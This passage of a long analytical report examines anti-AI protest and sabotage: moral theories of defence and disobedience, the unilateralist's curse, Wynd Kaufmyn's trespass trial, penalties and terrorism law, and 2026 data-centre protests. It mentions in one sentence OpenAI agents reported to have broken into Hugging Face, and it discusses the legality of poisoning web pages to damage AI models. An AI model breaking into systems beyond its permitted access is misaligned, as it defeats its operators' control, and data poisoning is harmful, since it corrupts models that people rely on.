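Malm's argument for sabotaging pipelines is weaker when applied to data centres. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so each machine that stops burning fuel prevents a little warming. But if Yudkowsky is right, damaging one data centre does nothing to prevent extinction, because development continues elsewhere. Repeated damage could make investors nervous, as the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences did, but the British government rescued that company, and governments want AI much more than they wanted Huntingdon. Data poisoning fits Malm's argument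 badly because it does little damage to the machine's owner.

### Defending other people

The challenge to AI's opponents rests on the ordinary morality of defending others, which usually has four requirements:

- **Imminence:** the harm is about to happen.
- **Necessity:** no less harmful method would prevent it.
- **Proportion:** the defender does not cause too much harm compared with the harm prevented.
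- **Liability:** the person whom the defender harms is morally responsible for the threat.

Courts apply a stricter version of some of these tests when a defendant pleads necessity.

Activists have a good answer to the objection that the danger is not imminent. The last chance to stop a superintelligence might come well before it could hurt anyone, so waiting for immediate danger could mean acting too late. Imminence matters mainly because a distant threat is less certain and leaves time for other remedies. Relaxing the imminence requirement therefore makes it more important to show that force is necessary, and Yudkowsky's point that companies would replace any executive they lost is a reason to doubt that it is.

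The requirement that lawbreaking or force be proportionate is too easy to meet when someone expects human extinction, because almost any harm looks small beside eight billion deaths. The comparison must therefore also include how likely the act is to prevent those deaths.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that people lose their protection from defensive force if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. Altman can't plead ignorance of the danger, because he signed a public statement in 2023 that AI carries a risk of extinction. He can say that his work is legal and that a careful company makes the world safer. But even someone who rejects these arguments has to show that harming him would reduce the threat, because otherwise the attack is punishment rather than defence. A fire at his house would also endanger security guards, relatives and neighbours,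 who aren't responsible for the threat.

The four approaches give these results for the main kinds of act:

| Act | Rawls | Delmas | Malm | Defence of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door blockade | Possible if open and meant to persuade; the injustice is disputed | Easier to justify | Acceptable | Little harm, but little direct protection |
| Data poisoning | No, because it is covert | Possible in principle; harm to users counts against it | Poor fit | No, if it harms people who threaten nobody |
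| Property damage | No, except perhaps minor symbolic damage | Possible if it protects people | Central case, if nobody is at risk | Only if it would reduce the danger |
| Attack on a person | No | Only to resist an attacker | No | No, because it is unlikely to help |

### Ten groups and one mistake

Even an activist who accepts one of the more permissive theories may misjudge whether an act will help. The more people are able to act, the more likely one of them is to make this mistake and act on it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named this problem and gave the example of 20 countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. Even if every country wants what is best for the world, the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

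Suppose ten groups are considering the same act of sabotage, which would in fact do harm. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten correctly hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65%. In general, if each of *N* groups has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

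| Groups able to act | Chance that at least one acts wrongly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Real groups do not judge independently, because they read many of the same essays. If all ten always made the same mistake together, the chance would stay at 10%. The true figure would probably lie between 10% and the figure for independent groups.

One remedy is to require a larger estimated benefit before acting when other people could also carry out the act. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate equals the act's true value plus a random error. Under their assumptions, someone who is the only person able to act should do so whenever the act looks beneficial. If four people can act, each should do so only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as a typical error. People can also share their evidence first, or defer to a vote or an existing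 law. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the later version of the paper, sums up such deference as "comply in action, defy in thought".

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act alone have often made the world better. The 2016 paper on the curse discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. It replies that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. Unlike sabotage, which makes the decision for everyone, his leak gave the public information and left the next decision to others.

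AI companies face the same problem. If several of them could build a superintelligence, the one most confident that it is safe may decide for all of humanity. This is a strong argument for binding rules on the companies, and deferring to existing law won't help where no law restricts them. But it does not make saboteurs better judges, because the groups most likely to act are also those most confident that sabotage will help.

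### When large stakes count on both sides

People who think that extinction justifies desperate measures often count only the chance of success. In a second example, again with invented figures, an attack has a 5% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and a 30% chance of causing a backlash that raises it by 0.05 percentage points, perhaps because politicians no longer want to be seen with anyone who supports a treaty.

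- **Expected reduction:** 5% of 0.1 is 0.005 percentage points.
- **Expected increase:** 30% of 0.05 is 0.015 percentage points.

The attack therefore raises the risk by 0.01 percentage points on average. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, not counting anyone hurt in the attack. Assuming a worse catastrophe would not help the attacker's case, because it would multiply the good and bad effects equally.

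Different figures could reverse the result. With the same possible backlash, the attack would break even at a 15% chance of success and look beneficial at 20%. Nobody can estimate such numbers to within a few points, and someone already inclined to attack will probably choose optimistic ones. The arithmetic can't prove that violence always fails, but it shows that believing AI threatens human extinction is not enough to justify an attack, because the attacker also needs to know how governments, companies and the public would react.

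### Are there still lawful ways to act?

Rawls treats civil disobedience as a last resort but does not require people to exhaust every legal method, since they can always make another speech. It is enough if their past efforts have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic". In late 2026 people worried about frontier AI had four main lawful routes:

- **State law.** California's SB 53 has been in force since January, and New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.
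- **European law.** Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose AI models, fine them, and restrict or withdraw a model that poses serious risks.
- **The White House accord.** President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.
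- **The companies' own proposals.** In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate the speed of development and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

There is a strong case that these measures are too weak. None of them forbids a company to train a superintelligence. SB 53 holds developers only to frameworks they write themselves, and its penalties are small. European regulators' powers mainly cover models offered in Europe, so they may not reach one that a company uses only internally in California. The accord is voluntary, and Amodei did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone.

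Governments may also act too late. They opened the nuclear non-proliferation treaty for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, while Stop AI fears extinction within a few years. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that nuclear controls came only after the shocks of Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. If the first disaster caused by superintelligence kills everyone, governments may never get a shock that makes them act. Someone who believes this can reasonably conclude that current laws will not protect them.

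But it seems the majority could still be moved. Two years earlier, the American and European powers were not in force and the accord did not exist. Most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll already wanted developers to hold off on superintelligence. Politicians sometimes listen too. Yudkowsky says he told the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centres that an AI in another country would be just as dangerous. The sponsors later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. He can't be certain that he caused the change, and the ban is still only a proposal, but the change suggests that ordinary persuasion still has some effect.

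The weakness of current law is a reasonable argument for a short, open blockade meant to make legislators act faster. If the protesters are wrong about the danger, they will have delayed some office workers and will answer for it in court. Some people may still think a blockade is premature while lawful campaigning is making progress.

A saboteur or attacker has to show that force is more likely to work than legislation, not just that legislation is slow. One commenter asked Yudkowsky what people should do if "the Law refuses to act". On Yudkowsky's view of the danger, they would still need most of the world's governments to agree to a ban. A firebombing gives those governments no new reason to trust one another, and it would probably make them less willing to listen to the people asking for the ban.

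## The Kaufmyn trial and what the law allows, summer 2026

Stop AI had wanted to present the danger of superintelligence to a jury, and Wynd Kaufmyn's trial gave it the chance. A leading AI researcher testified for her, but the jury convicted her.

### From the chained door to the jail

The case arose from the blockade of 22 February 2025, when the protesters chained OpenAI's front door and refused a police offer to let them continue on the public sidewalk. OpenAI had called 911, and the police cited the protesters and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

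Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime in US law:

- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse at a riot

Nobody rioted, but the last offence also applies to people who stay at an unlawful assembly after police tell them to leave. In California, two people who meet to do something illegal can be an unlawful assembly.

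The defence wanted Sam Altman to testify about the danger of AI because he had once described its worst outcome as "lights out for all of us". An investigator for the city's public defender served the subpoena on him on stage at San Francisco's Sydney Goldstein Theater on 3 November 2025. The moderator blocked the investigator, and the paper went to theatre staff, according to The Express Tribune. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* took this to mean that Altman would have to appear in court. At a hearing on 21 November, the court only postponed the trial to 5 December, as Levy (2025) reported in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*. It later postponed the case again.

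A judge quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn's lawyers hoped to issue it again, but there is no report that Altman testified. His testimony might not have helped her much, because his warnings were already public and he would probably have told the jury that OpenAI was working to make AI safe.

Kaufmyn had only a few days' notice that her trial was starting. She faced up to a year in jail and guessed that she would get about 30 days. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and prominent AI researcher, testified for the defence about how hard it is to guarantee that future systems will be safe. Russell also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but that court heard less about the dangers of AI. The judge there warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by them, according to SecurityWeek.

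In June 2026 the jury found her guilty on all four counts. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", according to her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The offence does not apply to people engaged in constitutionally protected activity, which may explain the ruling. The dismissal made little practical difference, because one of the remaining counts was trespassing with the intent to interfere with a business.

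Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven because each day served counted as two. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. On 14 August sheriff's deputies handcuffed her while supporters outside the courthouse called for her release, NDTV reported.

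She seems to be the first person to serve a sentence for an anti-AI protest. News reports called her the first person jailed for one, but Guido Reichstadter had spent time in jail before her, after his arrest in December 2025. He was free by the time her trial began, since he spoke at her press conference that morning.

Kaufmyn's lawyer said she would challenge the order to stay away from OpenAI, but no appeal against the conviction has been reported. No verdict over the 2024 blockades has been reported against Reichstadter or Sam Kirchner, who is missing.

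### What the prosecutor and her supporters made of it

Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, overstated what the jury decided when she said the verdict rejected the idea "that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". None of the four offences requires proof that anyone was in danger, and her office's account of the evidence describes no danger. A chained office exit could trap people in a fire, but this office was closed that Saturday.

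Some supporters exaggerated in the other direction. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, said Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks broke the segregation rule she was protesting, whereas Kaufmyn does not object to trespassing laws. Krueger is also not impartial, because he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that Stop AI's press coordinator described as loosely affiliated with the group.

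Writing on behalf of the Human Rights Research Center in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, Khan (2026) condemned the jailing as a threat to peaceful protest. The police offer weakens this complaint, because Kaufmyn could have said everything she wanted to say from the sidewalk, and the court punished her for blocking the door. The center's narrower request, that courts avoid disproportionate punishment, is more reasonable. A week in jail is a real penalty for a nonviolent protester who delayed very little work, though far below the maximum.

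### The six elements of necessity

California's judges developed the necessity defence without a statute. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the standard wording that judges read to juries, requires the defendant to prove six things:

1. The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone.
2. There was no adequate legal alternative.
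3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The defendant only has to show that each point is more likely than not to be true, a much lower standard than the prosecution has to meet. But the defence fails if any one point isn't proved, and a judge can keep the defence from the jury if the defendant lacks substantial evidence for even one.

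IBTimes UK reports that Kaufmyn argued necessity and that the jury rejected it. The district attorney's announcement does not mention the defence, so it is unclear what Begert told the jurors about it. Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so it is also unclear which part of her argument failed.

She had a strong case on three of the elements. A chain on the door of a closed office posed little danger compared with human extinction. Her belief was plainly sincere, since she had been jailed before for protests against nuclear weapons and war and was willing to go again. She had taught computing for decades but had no part in building the systems she feared.

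The emergency requirement was a much bigger problem. On 30 April 2026, a few weeks before her conviction, a California appeals court ruled on it in the case of Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere. Hsiung had led hundreds of activists onto an egg farm in 2018 and supported an action at a duck farm in 2019. According to Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the activists had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian and trained volunteers well in advance. The court held that people who prepare so thoroughly can't claim a sudden emergency left them no choice.

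Stop AI's blockade needed less preparation, but it was one of a series, and the group had long planned to plead necessity. Under the Hsiung ruling, such planning counts against the defence, and protesters who choose the date and bring a padlock will rarely be able to show that events forced them to act.

Hsiung's supporters think this is too strict. In *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*, Roemer (2026) reports that Christopher Berry, a lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project, argued that cruelty remains an emergency as long as it continues and the authorities refuse to stop it. Opponents of AI could make the same argument about the race to build superintelligence, but it would be harder for them because the extinction Kaufmyn feared is a prediction, whereas Hsiung could point to animals that were already sick and injured.

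Kaufmyn's legal alternatives were another difficulty. The appeals court noted that Hsiung had not used a procedure in California law for reporting suspected cruelty. Kaufmyn could have lobbied and demonstrated. After her sentencing, she said that Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She can fairly reply that an alternative must be adequate and that San Francisco's supervisors can't stop a worldwide race, but chaining one company's door couldn't stop it either.

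This also affects whether a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary. Russell's evidence on AI safety could help show that fear of AI is reasonable, but not that a padlock would prevent the harm. Massachusetts's model jury instruction, *Instruction 9.240 Necessity* (2017), is more explicit on this point. It requires a danger that is not "debatable or speculative" and a reasonable expectation that the act will directly reduce it. A blockade meant to persuade the public could reduce the danger only indirectly.

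An uncertain date makes several of these elements harder to prove together. If the danger is three years away, the upper end of Kaufmyn's estimate, legislators still have time to act and there is hardly an emergency. A defendant who says it is three weeks away has a clearer emergency, but few experts would agree with that date. The California test, as courts now apply it, makes little allowance for cases where the last chance to prevent a disaster comes long before the disaster itself.

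### A possible route through mistake of law

The Hsiung ruling also gave activists a new argument. The court reversed two of his three convictions because the trial judge had not let him argue that he honestly, though wrongly, believed necessity made his actions lawful. One of the two was for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, the same offence as Kaufmyn's. The opinion, reproduced in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *People v. Hsiung* (2026), limits the argument to crimes that require a specific intent, and the court upheld his conviction for simply refusing to leave.

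Hsiung also had better evidence of an honest mistake than most protesters will have. He carried a written opinion from a law professor onto the egg farm and showed it to the owner. Accounts of Kaufmyn's trial mention nothing similar. Even if she could use the honest-mistake argument, it would probably not affect her convictions for unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

The ruling may not last, as Hsiung and California's attorney general both asked the state's Supreme Court to review it, for different reasons. The attorney general's office complained that "a belief in necessity is now a defense". This is a little unfair, because the opinion requires a good-faith mistake about the law and not just a strong moral conviction, but jurors may find the two hard to separate. The Sonoma County prosecutor stressed that "strong beliefs do not create a legal right to trespass", KRCB reported.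 If the ruling stands, it could matter in any trial of Reichstadter on a charge that requires specific intent.

Activists who face federal charges in California will find it harder to argue a necessity defence to a jury. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, the model instruction for federal courts in the western states, explains that the judge must first find evidence for every element of the defence, viewing the defendant's evidence in the most favourable light.

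### The Golden Gate Bridge and climate trials

Another blockade trial ended in San Francisco that summer. On 15 April 2024 seven people protesting about Gaza had stopped their cars on the Golden Gate Bridge and linked arms through pipes across the southbound lanes, holding up traffic for four hours. On 2 July 2026 a jury convicted them of several misdemeanours but could not agree on misdemeanour trespass or felony conspiracy, the most serious charge. David (2026), in *Golden Gate Bridge pro-Palestine protesters convicted on most charges, but felonies fail*, reported that each could have received about five years in prison. In August the court sentenced each to 30 days and a $1,000 fine, and prosecutors dropped the felony charges, according to Scripps News' *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters* (2026).

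Their sentences were about twice as long as Kaufmyn's, but they disrupted far more people, and drivers stuck on a bridge cannot easily leave. Relative to the harm done, Kaufmyn's sentence looks harsher. But two different judges passed the sentences, and a handful of cases can't show whether San Francisco's courts are harder on opponents of AI.

Organisers in California risk a felony conspiracy charge, because an agreement between two people to commit a misdemeanour can itself be a felony. Prosecutors used this charge against Hsiung for planning a trespass, and he served about half of a 90-day sentence. Kaufmyn faced only misdemeanour charges, although her blockade was also a group effort.

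Climate activists have sometimes persuaded jurors where Stop AI did not. In February 2020 a judge in Portland, Oregon, let a jury consider a necessity defense in the trial of five activists who had blocked a railway line serving an oil terminal. The jurors could not agree, and most of them reportedly wanted to acquit. The activists had an advantage over Kaufmyn because scientists had already measured the warming they wanted to prevent. They also blocked the track that carried the oil, while Kaufmyn blocked an office where no models were being trained.

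Jurors may also hesitate to convict when they have no legal defence to consider. In London a judge withdrew every defence from six health workers accused of causing £200,000 of damage in a climate protest at JPMorgan in 2022. The jury still could not reach a verdict, and prosecutors asked for a retrial, Real Media reported. English juries could once acquit more freely, as they did in the Greenpeace crop trial of 2000. Index on Censorship reports that courts now mostly prevent defendants from using their beliefs as a lawful excuse for damage or disruption.

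### The law by kind of act

Kaufmyn's case concerned only trespass and obstruction. The table lists the main rules for the wider range of acts that people have used, or might use, against AI companies. Maximum penalties are for a first offence without aggravating circumstances unless otherwise noted. Actual sentences are usually much lower.

| Act | United States | European contrast |
|---|---|---|
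| Publishing criticism | Lawful. A prominent company that sues for defamation must usually prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. | England: also a civil matter, but the publisher usually has to prove that the statement was true, and the company must show serious financial loss. |
| Trespass | California: up to 6 months in jail and a $1,000 fine for refusing to leave private property. | England: ordinary trespass at a business is usually a civil matter. Trespass that obstructs lawful activity carries up to 3 months. |
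| Covert recording | Federal law: up to 5 years for secretly recording a conversation between other people. California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. | Germany: up to 3 years, even for recording one's own private conversation without the other person's consent. |
| Taking trade secrets | Federal law: up to 10 years, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. | Germany: usually up to 3 years, or 5 in serious cases. |
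| Interfering with computers | Federal law: up to 10 years for intentional damage that causes serious loss. | England: up to 10 years for unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer, and more if they cause or risk very serious harm. |
| Damaging property | California: up to 3 years for damage of $400 or more. Federal law: 5 to 20 years for using fire or explosives against business property. | England: up to 10 years, or life for arson. |
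| Attacking people | California: life, with the possibility of parole, for attempted premeditated murder. Federal law allows the death penalty for some murders. | England: up to life for attempted murder. There is no death penalty. |

European law is sometimes harsher than California's. England's maximum penalty for property damage is more than three times California's. Its penalty for obstructing a business is mild, but prosecutors can choose a more serious charge. Since 2022, people who intentionally cause a public nuisance there, for example by seriously obstructing the public, have faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors can also charge people with conspiracy to cause a public nuisance before anyone has blocked anything, because conspiracy requires only an agreement. In *Sentence R v Daniel Knorr and others* (MacAdam, 2025), a judge in Manchester sentenced Just Stop Oil supporters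 for this offence.

For employees who want to expose a company, the exceptions to trade secret law matter more than the penalties. US law protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. European Union law can also excuse a person who reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest, which may cover a disclosure to a journalist. Neither rule clearly protects an employee who discloses a lawful but dangerous project. An activist who takes a job to copy secrets would be in an even weaker position, because a court would have reason to doubt their motives.

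The heaviest penalties in the table are for violence. Daniel Moreno-Gama, who has pleaded not guilty, faces a possible life sentence over the attack on Altman's home.

### When an act becomes terrorism

US federal law defines domestic terrorism as a crime, committed mainly inside the country, that is dangerous to human life and appears intended to do one of three things:

- intimidate or coerce a civilian population
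- influence government policy by intimidation or coercion
- affect a government's conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping

A sit-in at an office door does not meet this definition, because it endangers nobody's life. Firebombing an occupied house is dangerous enough, but prosecutors must also show that the attacker had one of the listed purposes. An attack motivated only by revenge on a chief executive would not meet the definition, even if it terrified people.

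Domestic terrorism is not a separate federal crime. Prosecutors charge the underlying crime, such as arson or a shooting, and the label mainly affects how the FBI investigates. But a related sentencing rule can greatly lengthen a prison term. It applies to a list of federal crimes, including arson and some damage to computers and energy facilities, if the offender meant to influence a government by coercion or retaliate against it. Some crimes on the list don't require any danger to life. In 2021 a federal judge applied the rule to Jessica Reznicek, who had damaged equipment on the Dakota Access oil pipeline, and sentenced her to eight years. She argued that she had targeted a private company, not the government. An appeals court upheld her sentence the next year without ruling on that argument, because it found the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the rule.

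Because the question is unresolved, a saboteur who wants only to stop OpenAI could argue that no government was the target. Publishing a demand for a government ban would give prosecutors much better evidence of political coercion.

States have their own terrorism laws, and some are broader. Georgia's covers attempts to disable critical infrastructure for political ends and carries up to 35 years in prison. After a music festival in March 2023, the state charged 23 people with domestic terrorism over protests against "Cop City", a police training centre near Atlanta. The Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Cop City domestic terrorism charge dismissed over speedy trial and due process* (2025) reports that prosecutors had still not brought the charges before a grand jury 29 months later. A judge then dismissed the charge against one defendant, Jamie Marsicano, though the state may bring it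 again. In June 2026 another Georgia judge dismissed felony charges against three activists from the same movement because the attorney general's office had violated their right to due process, according to Mainline's *Judge dismisses charges against Stop Cop City activists* (2026). The judges dismissed these charges because of how the state handled the cases, so the rulings do little to show what counts as terrorism, but the cases do show that protesters can stand accused for years without a trial.

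British law can treat property damage as terrorism even if it endangers nobody. The damage must be serious, and the offender must intend to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. In June 2026 a judge applied this to four activists whom a jury had convicted of criminal damage to property belonging to the Israeli arms manufacturer Elbit Systems. The jury had also convicted one of them, Samuel Corner, of inflicting grievous bodily harm. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Charlotte Head and others sentencing remarks* (2026) record that none had a previous conviction and that the judge considered them "completely entitled" to their beliefs about Gaza.

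Newswav's *'My daughter was not given a fair trial'* reports that the finding added an extra year of supervision after release and a requirement to report personal details to the authorities for 15 years. One of the four, Leona Kamio, complained that the court had not let them explain to the jury why they chose Elbit (McEvoy 2026, *Palestine Activist, Jailed as 'Terrorist,' Speaks Out*). Her complaint has some merit, because the defendants' political purpose was irrelevant when the jury considered their guilt but central when the judge sentenced them.

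A British activist who wrecked a data centre to force a ban on superintelligence could plausibly receive the same treatment, but someone who broke one window probably would not, because the damage has to be serious. Gail Bradbrook, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, received a suspended 15-month sentence for breaking a window at the transport ministry in 2019, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Extinction Rebellion co-founder walks free from court for breaking government windows* (2023).

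### Poisoning one's own web pages

No court appears to have decided whether people may fill their own websites with material meant to damage an AI model. The closest US federal offence is knowingly transmitting information or code and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment of the integrity of data or a program. A prosecutor could argue that a poisoned page is information, that a model trained on it is an impaired program, and that Poison Fountain has openly said it intends to cause damage.

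The defence would have good replies. The website's owner does not break into anything or send the page to the company. The company's crawler requests the page, perhaps in violation of the site's robots.txt file, and the company then chooses to train on it. People also have a broad right to publish nonsense, and even falsehoods, on their own pages. An artist who alters her own pictures with Nightshade could also argue that she is protecting her work.

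To prove that the pages caused the damage, prosecutors would also have to show that a particular company collected the material, that its filters let it through, and that the model became worse as a result. Much of that evidence would have to come from the company, which might not want to reveal its training data in open court. The case would be easier if someone had slipped poisoned files into a company's private dataset, because that involves unauthorised access rather than just publication.

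English law forbids unauthorised acts meant to impair the reliability of data on a computer, but it is just as uncertain whether publishing a page that a crawler later copies is such an act. Civil claims are also possible, particularly if a poisoned model gives someone dangerous advice, but the injured person would first have to trace the error to whoever planted it.

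## Occupations and property damage, summer and autumn 2026

Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's San Francisco offices in February 2025 ended with three arrests. On 6 November 2026, Dutch police arrested between 150 and 200 people at a building site in Amsterdam. By then, students, climate activists and people living near planned data centres had joined the protests, and few of them gave human extinction as their reason. The 2026 protesters targeted a lobbying office and construction sites rather than OpenAI's offices, and unknown vandals attacked a research institute.

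### Amsterdam, June and July

Pure Data Centres is building three data centre towers about 85 metres high for Microsoft in the Sloterdijk district of Amsterdam. The project will cost more than $1 billion, according to Africanews' *Netherlands* (2026). Dozens of activists occupied and blocked the site in June, Metro's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026) reports.

In July activists from Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with a chemical liquid at a Microsoft data centre under construction in the city, probably the same site. *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the movement objected to the project because it exploited a loophole in the rules against "hyperscalers", the largest kind of data centre, and would use a "gigantic amount of power" in an area already short of it.

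Extinction Rebellion claimed that the liquid would weaken the concrete and steel. If the activists meant this seriously, they were attempting sabotage, which goes further than anything Stop AI did at OpenAI's doors. Secretly weakening a building could endanger the people who work in it, but Extinction Rebellion announced what it had done, which at least gave the builder a reason to inspect the structure.

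The physical effect was probably small, though Wilkins reported that it was unknown. Activists who entered the Sloterdijk site in November found a crane and scaffolding to climb, so if this was the same site, construction had continued.

### OpenAI's offices in Washington and Bellevue, August

The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, and QuitGPT planned the 10 August occupation of the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office, according to Wilkins's *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026). The two groups and the Young Democratic Socialists of America first held a training session on how students could organise against technology companies, Common Dreams reports. More than 30 students then went to the office, unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs accusing OpenAI of buying their senators.

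The office, a few blocks from the White House, was a sensible target for that complaint because OpenAI uses it to lobby politicians. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry, was expected to spend $200 million on the November elections. The occupation was one of many protests across more than 20 states that month at which organisers asked politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

Neither account mentions any damage. The police report gave "unlawful entry" as the reason for all 13 arrests, and no convictions have been reported. The students were appealing to voters and politicians, and their statement doesn't suggest that they hoped to interrupt OpenAI's work.

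On 14 August, the day Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail, demonstrators entered the lobby of another OpenAI office, in Bellevue near Seattle. They wore pink "AI agent" vests, carried balloons and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI", according to *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026). The joke was apparently about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. Of the protests that summer and autumn, this one was the most closely related to Stop AI's original worry that people could lose control of AI.

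### The Mila institute in Montreal, September

At about 11:45 p.m. on 15 September, police on patrol in Montreal found broken windows and graffiti at the offices of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. They believed about ten people were responsible and arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby, according to Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal*. Wilkins's *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026) reports that the police later released her without conditions. The vandals also damaged a nearby building belonging to an AI company that the reports do not name. One of the slogans on Mila's walls was "burn the data centers".

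Someone who opposes AI in general could easily see Mila as part of the industry. It has partnerships with technology companies, and most of its many researchers do not work on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, has warned of that risk, which makes Mila seem an odd choice for people who fear AI, but he stepped down as its scientific director in 2025.

The timing supports this explanation. The attack came hours before the opening of All In, a large AI conference that Mila had helped organise, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Bengio was due to speak there two days later. The vandals may have wanted attention while the industry and press were in town.

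They may instead have resented Bengio for being too moderate, as the Stop AI protester who shouted during one of his events in 2025 apparently did. The evidence for this is weaker, because the reported slogan was about data centres, not extinction or Bengio, and the damage to a second building suggests he was not the only target.

That summer, someone also smashed the windows of a self-service bakery in Montreal and left the words "Action anti tech" on the wall, according to Global News' *Montreal self-serve bakery vandalized again as anti-tech message left*. An anonymous group had claimed responsibility for an earlier theft there and accused the bakery of using facial recognition, which its owners denied. There is no evidence that the same people attacked Mila.

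Press reports from the days after the Mila attack mention no claim of responsibility, so the motive remains a guess. The attack was also a poor way to persuade anyone, because a slogan on a wall does not explain why a research institute should be punished for the growth of data centres.

### The Microsoft site in Amsterdam, November

On 6 November members of Geef Tegengas returned to the Sloterdijk site. They climbed the fence with ladders and cut a hole in it. Some went up the crane and scaffolding to hang a banner against AI, and others sprayed slogans on the concrete foundations. Metro reported that riot police used batons and pepper spray on activists at the fence. One officer was slightly injured, according to HotNews.ro's *Activiștii au invadat șantierul unui centru de date Microsoft din Amsterdam* (2026).

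Africanews reported that around 100 people got in, while the organisers claimed several hundred. The number of arrests suggests that either the Africanews figure was too low or police also arrested people outside the fence.

Police arrested protesters at a Microsoft data center on suspicion of trespassing. They also reported damage to the site and found items on some protesters that police believed had come from it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. The same article says the suspects were arrested for "domestic violence", almost certainly a mistranslation of *huisvredebreuk*, the Dutch word for trespass. Fakti.bg's *Около 200 души са задържани при протест срещу център на Microsoft* noted that no charges against individuals had yet been reported.

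A larger and more moderate campaign, Stop Dirty Data Centres, had called two days of protest in 15 European countries. It wanted to pause construction of large data centres until governments set clear rules, according to International Business Times' *Backlash Against Data Centers Grows* (2026). Fossielvrij NL, a Dutch group that campaigns against fossil fuels, held its own demonstration at the Amsterdam site that day. An AFP story, reposted by Head Topics as *Activists Halt Microsoft Data Centre Construction in Amsterdam*, says Fossielvrij also entered the site. But Metro lists it among the groups whose supporters watched from outside, and HotNews.ro reports that members of the wider campaign stayed behind the fence.

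The groups outside Amsterdam were mostly small and peaceful. About a dozen people protested at a data centre on the edge of Berlin and around 100 outside the Polish parliament. In Italy, more than 1,000 people from about 40 local committees had gathered in Milan for a demonstration on 10 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (2026).

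Geef Tegengas wanted to stop construction altogether. Its spokesman, Nathan Timmer, said the data centre would serve only "AI slop", AI warfare and surveillance, and vowed to keep protesting until the work stopped. The group also argued that the centre would use as much energy as all the households in Amsterdam, which Africanews said nobody had independently established.

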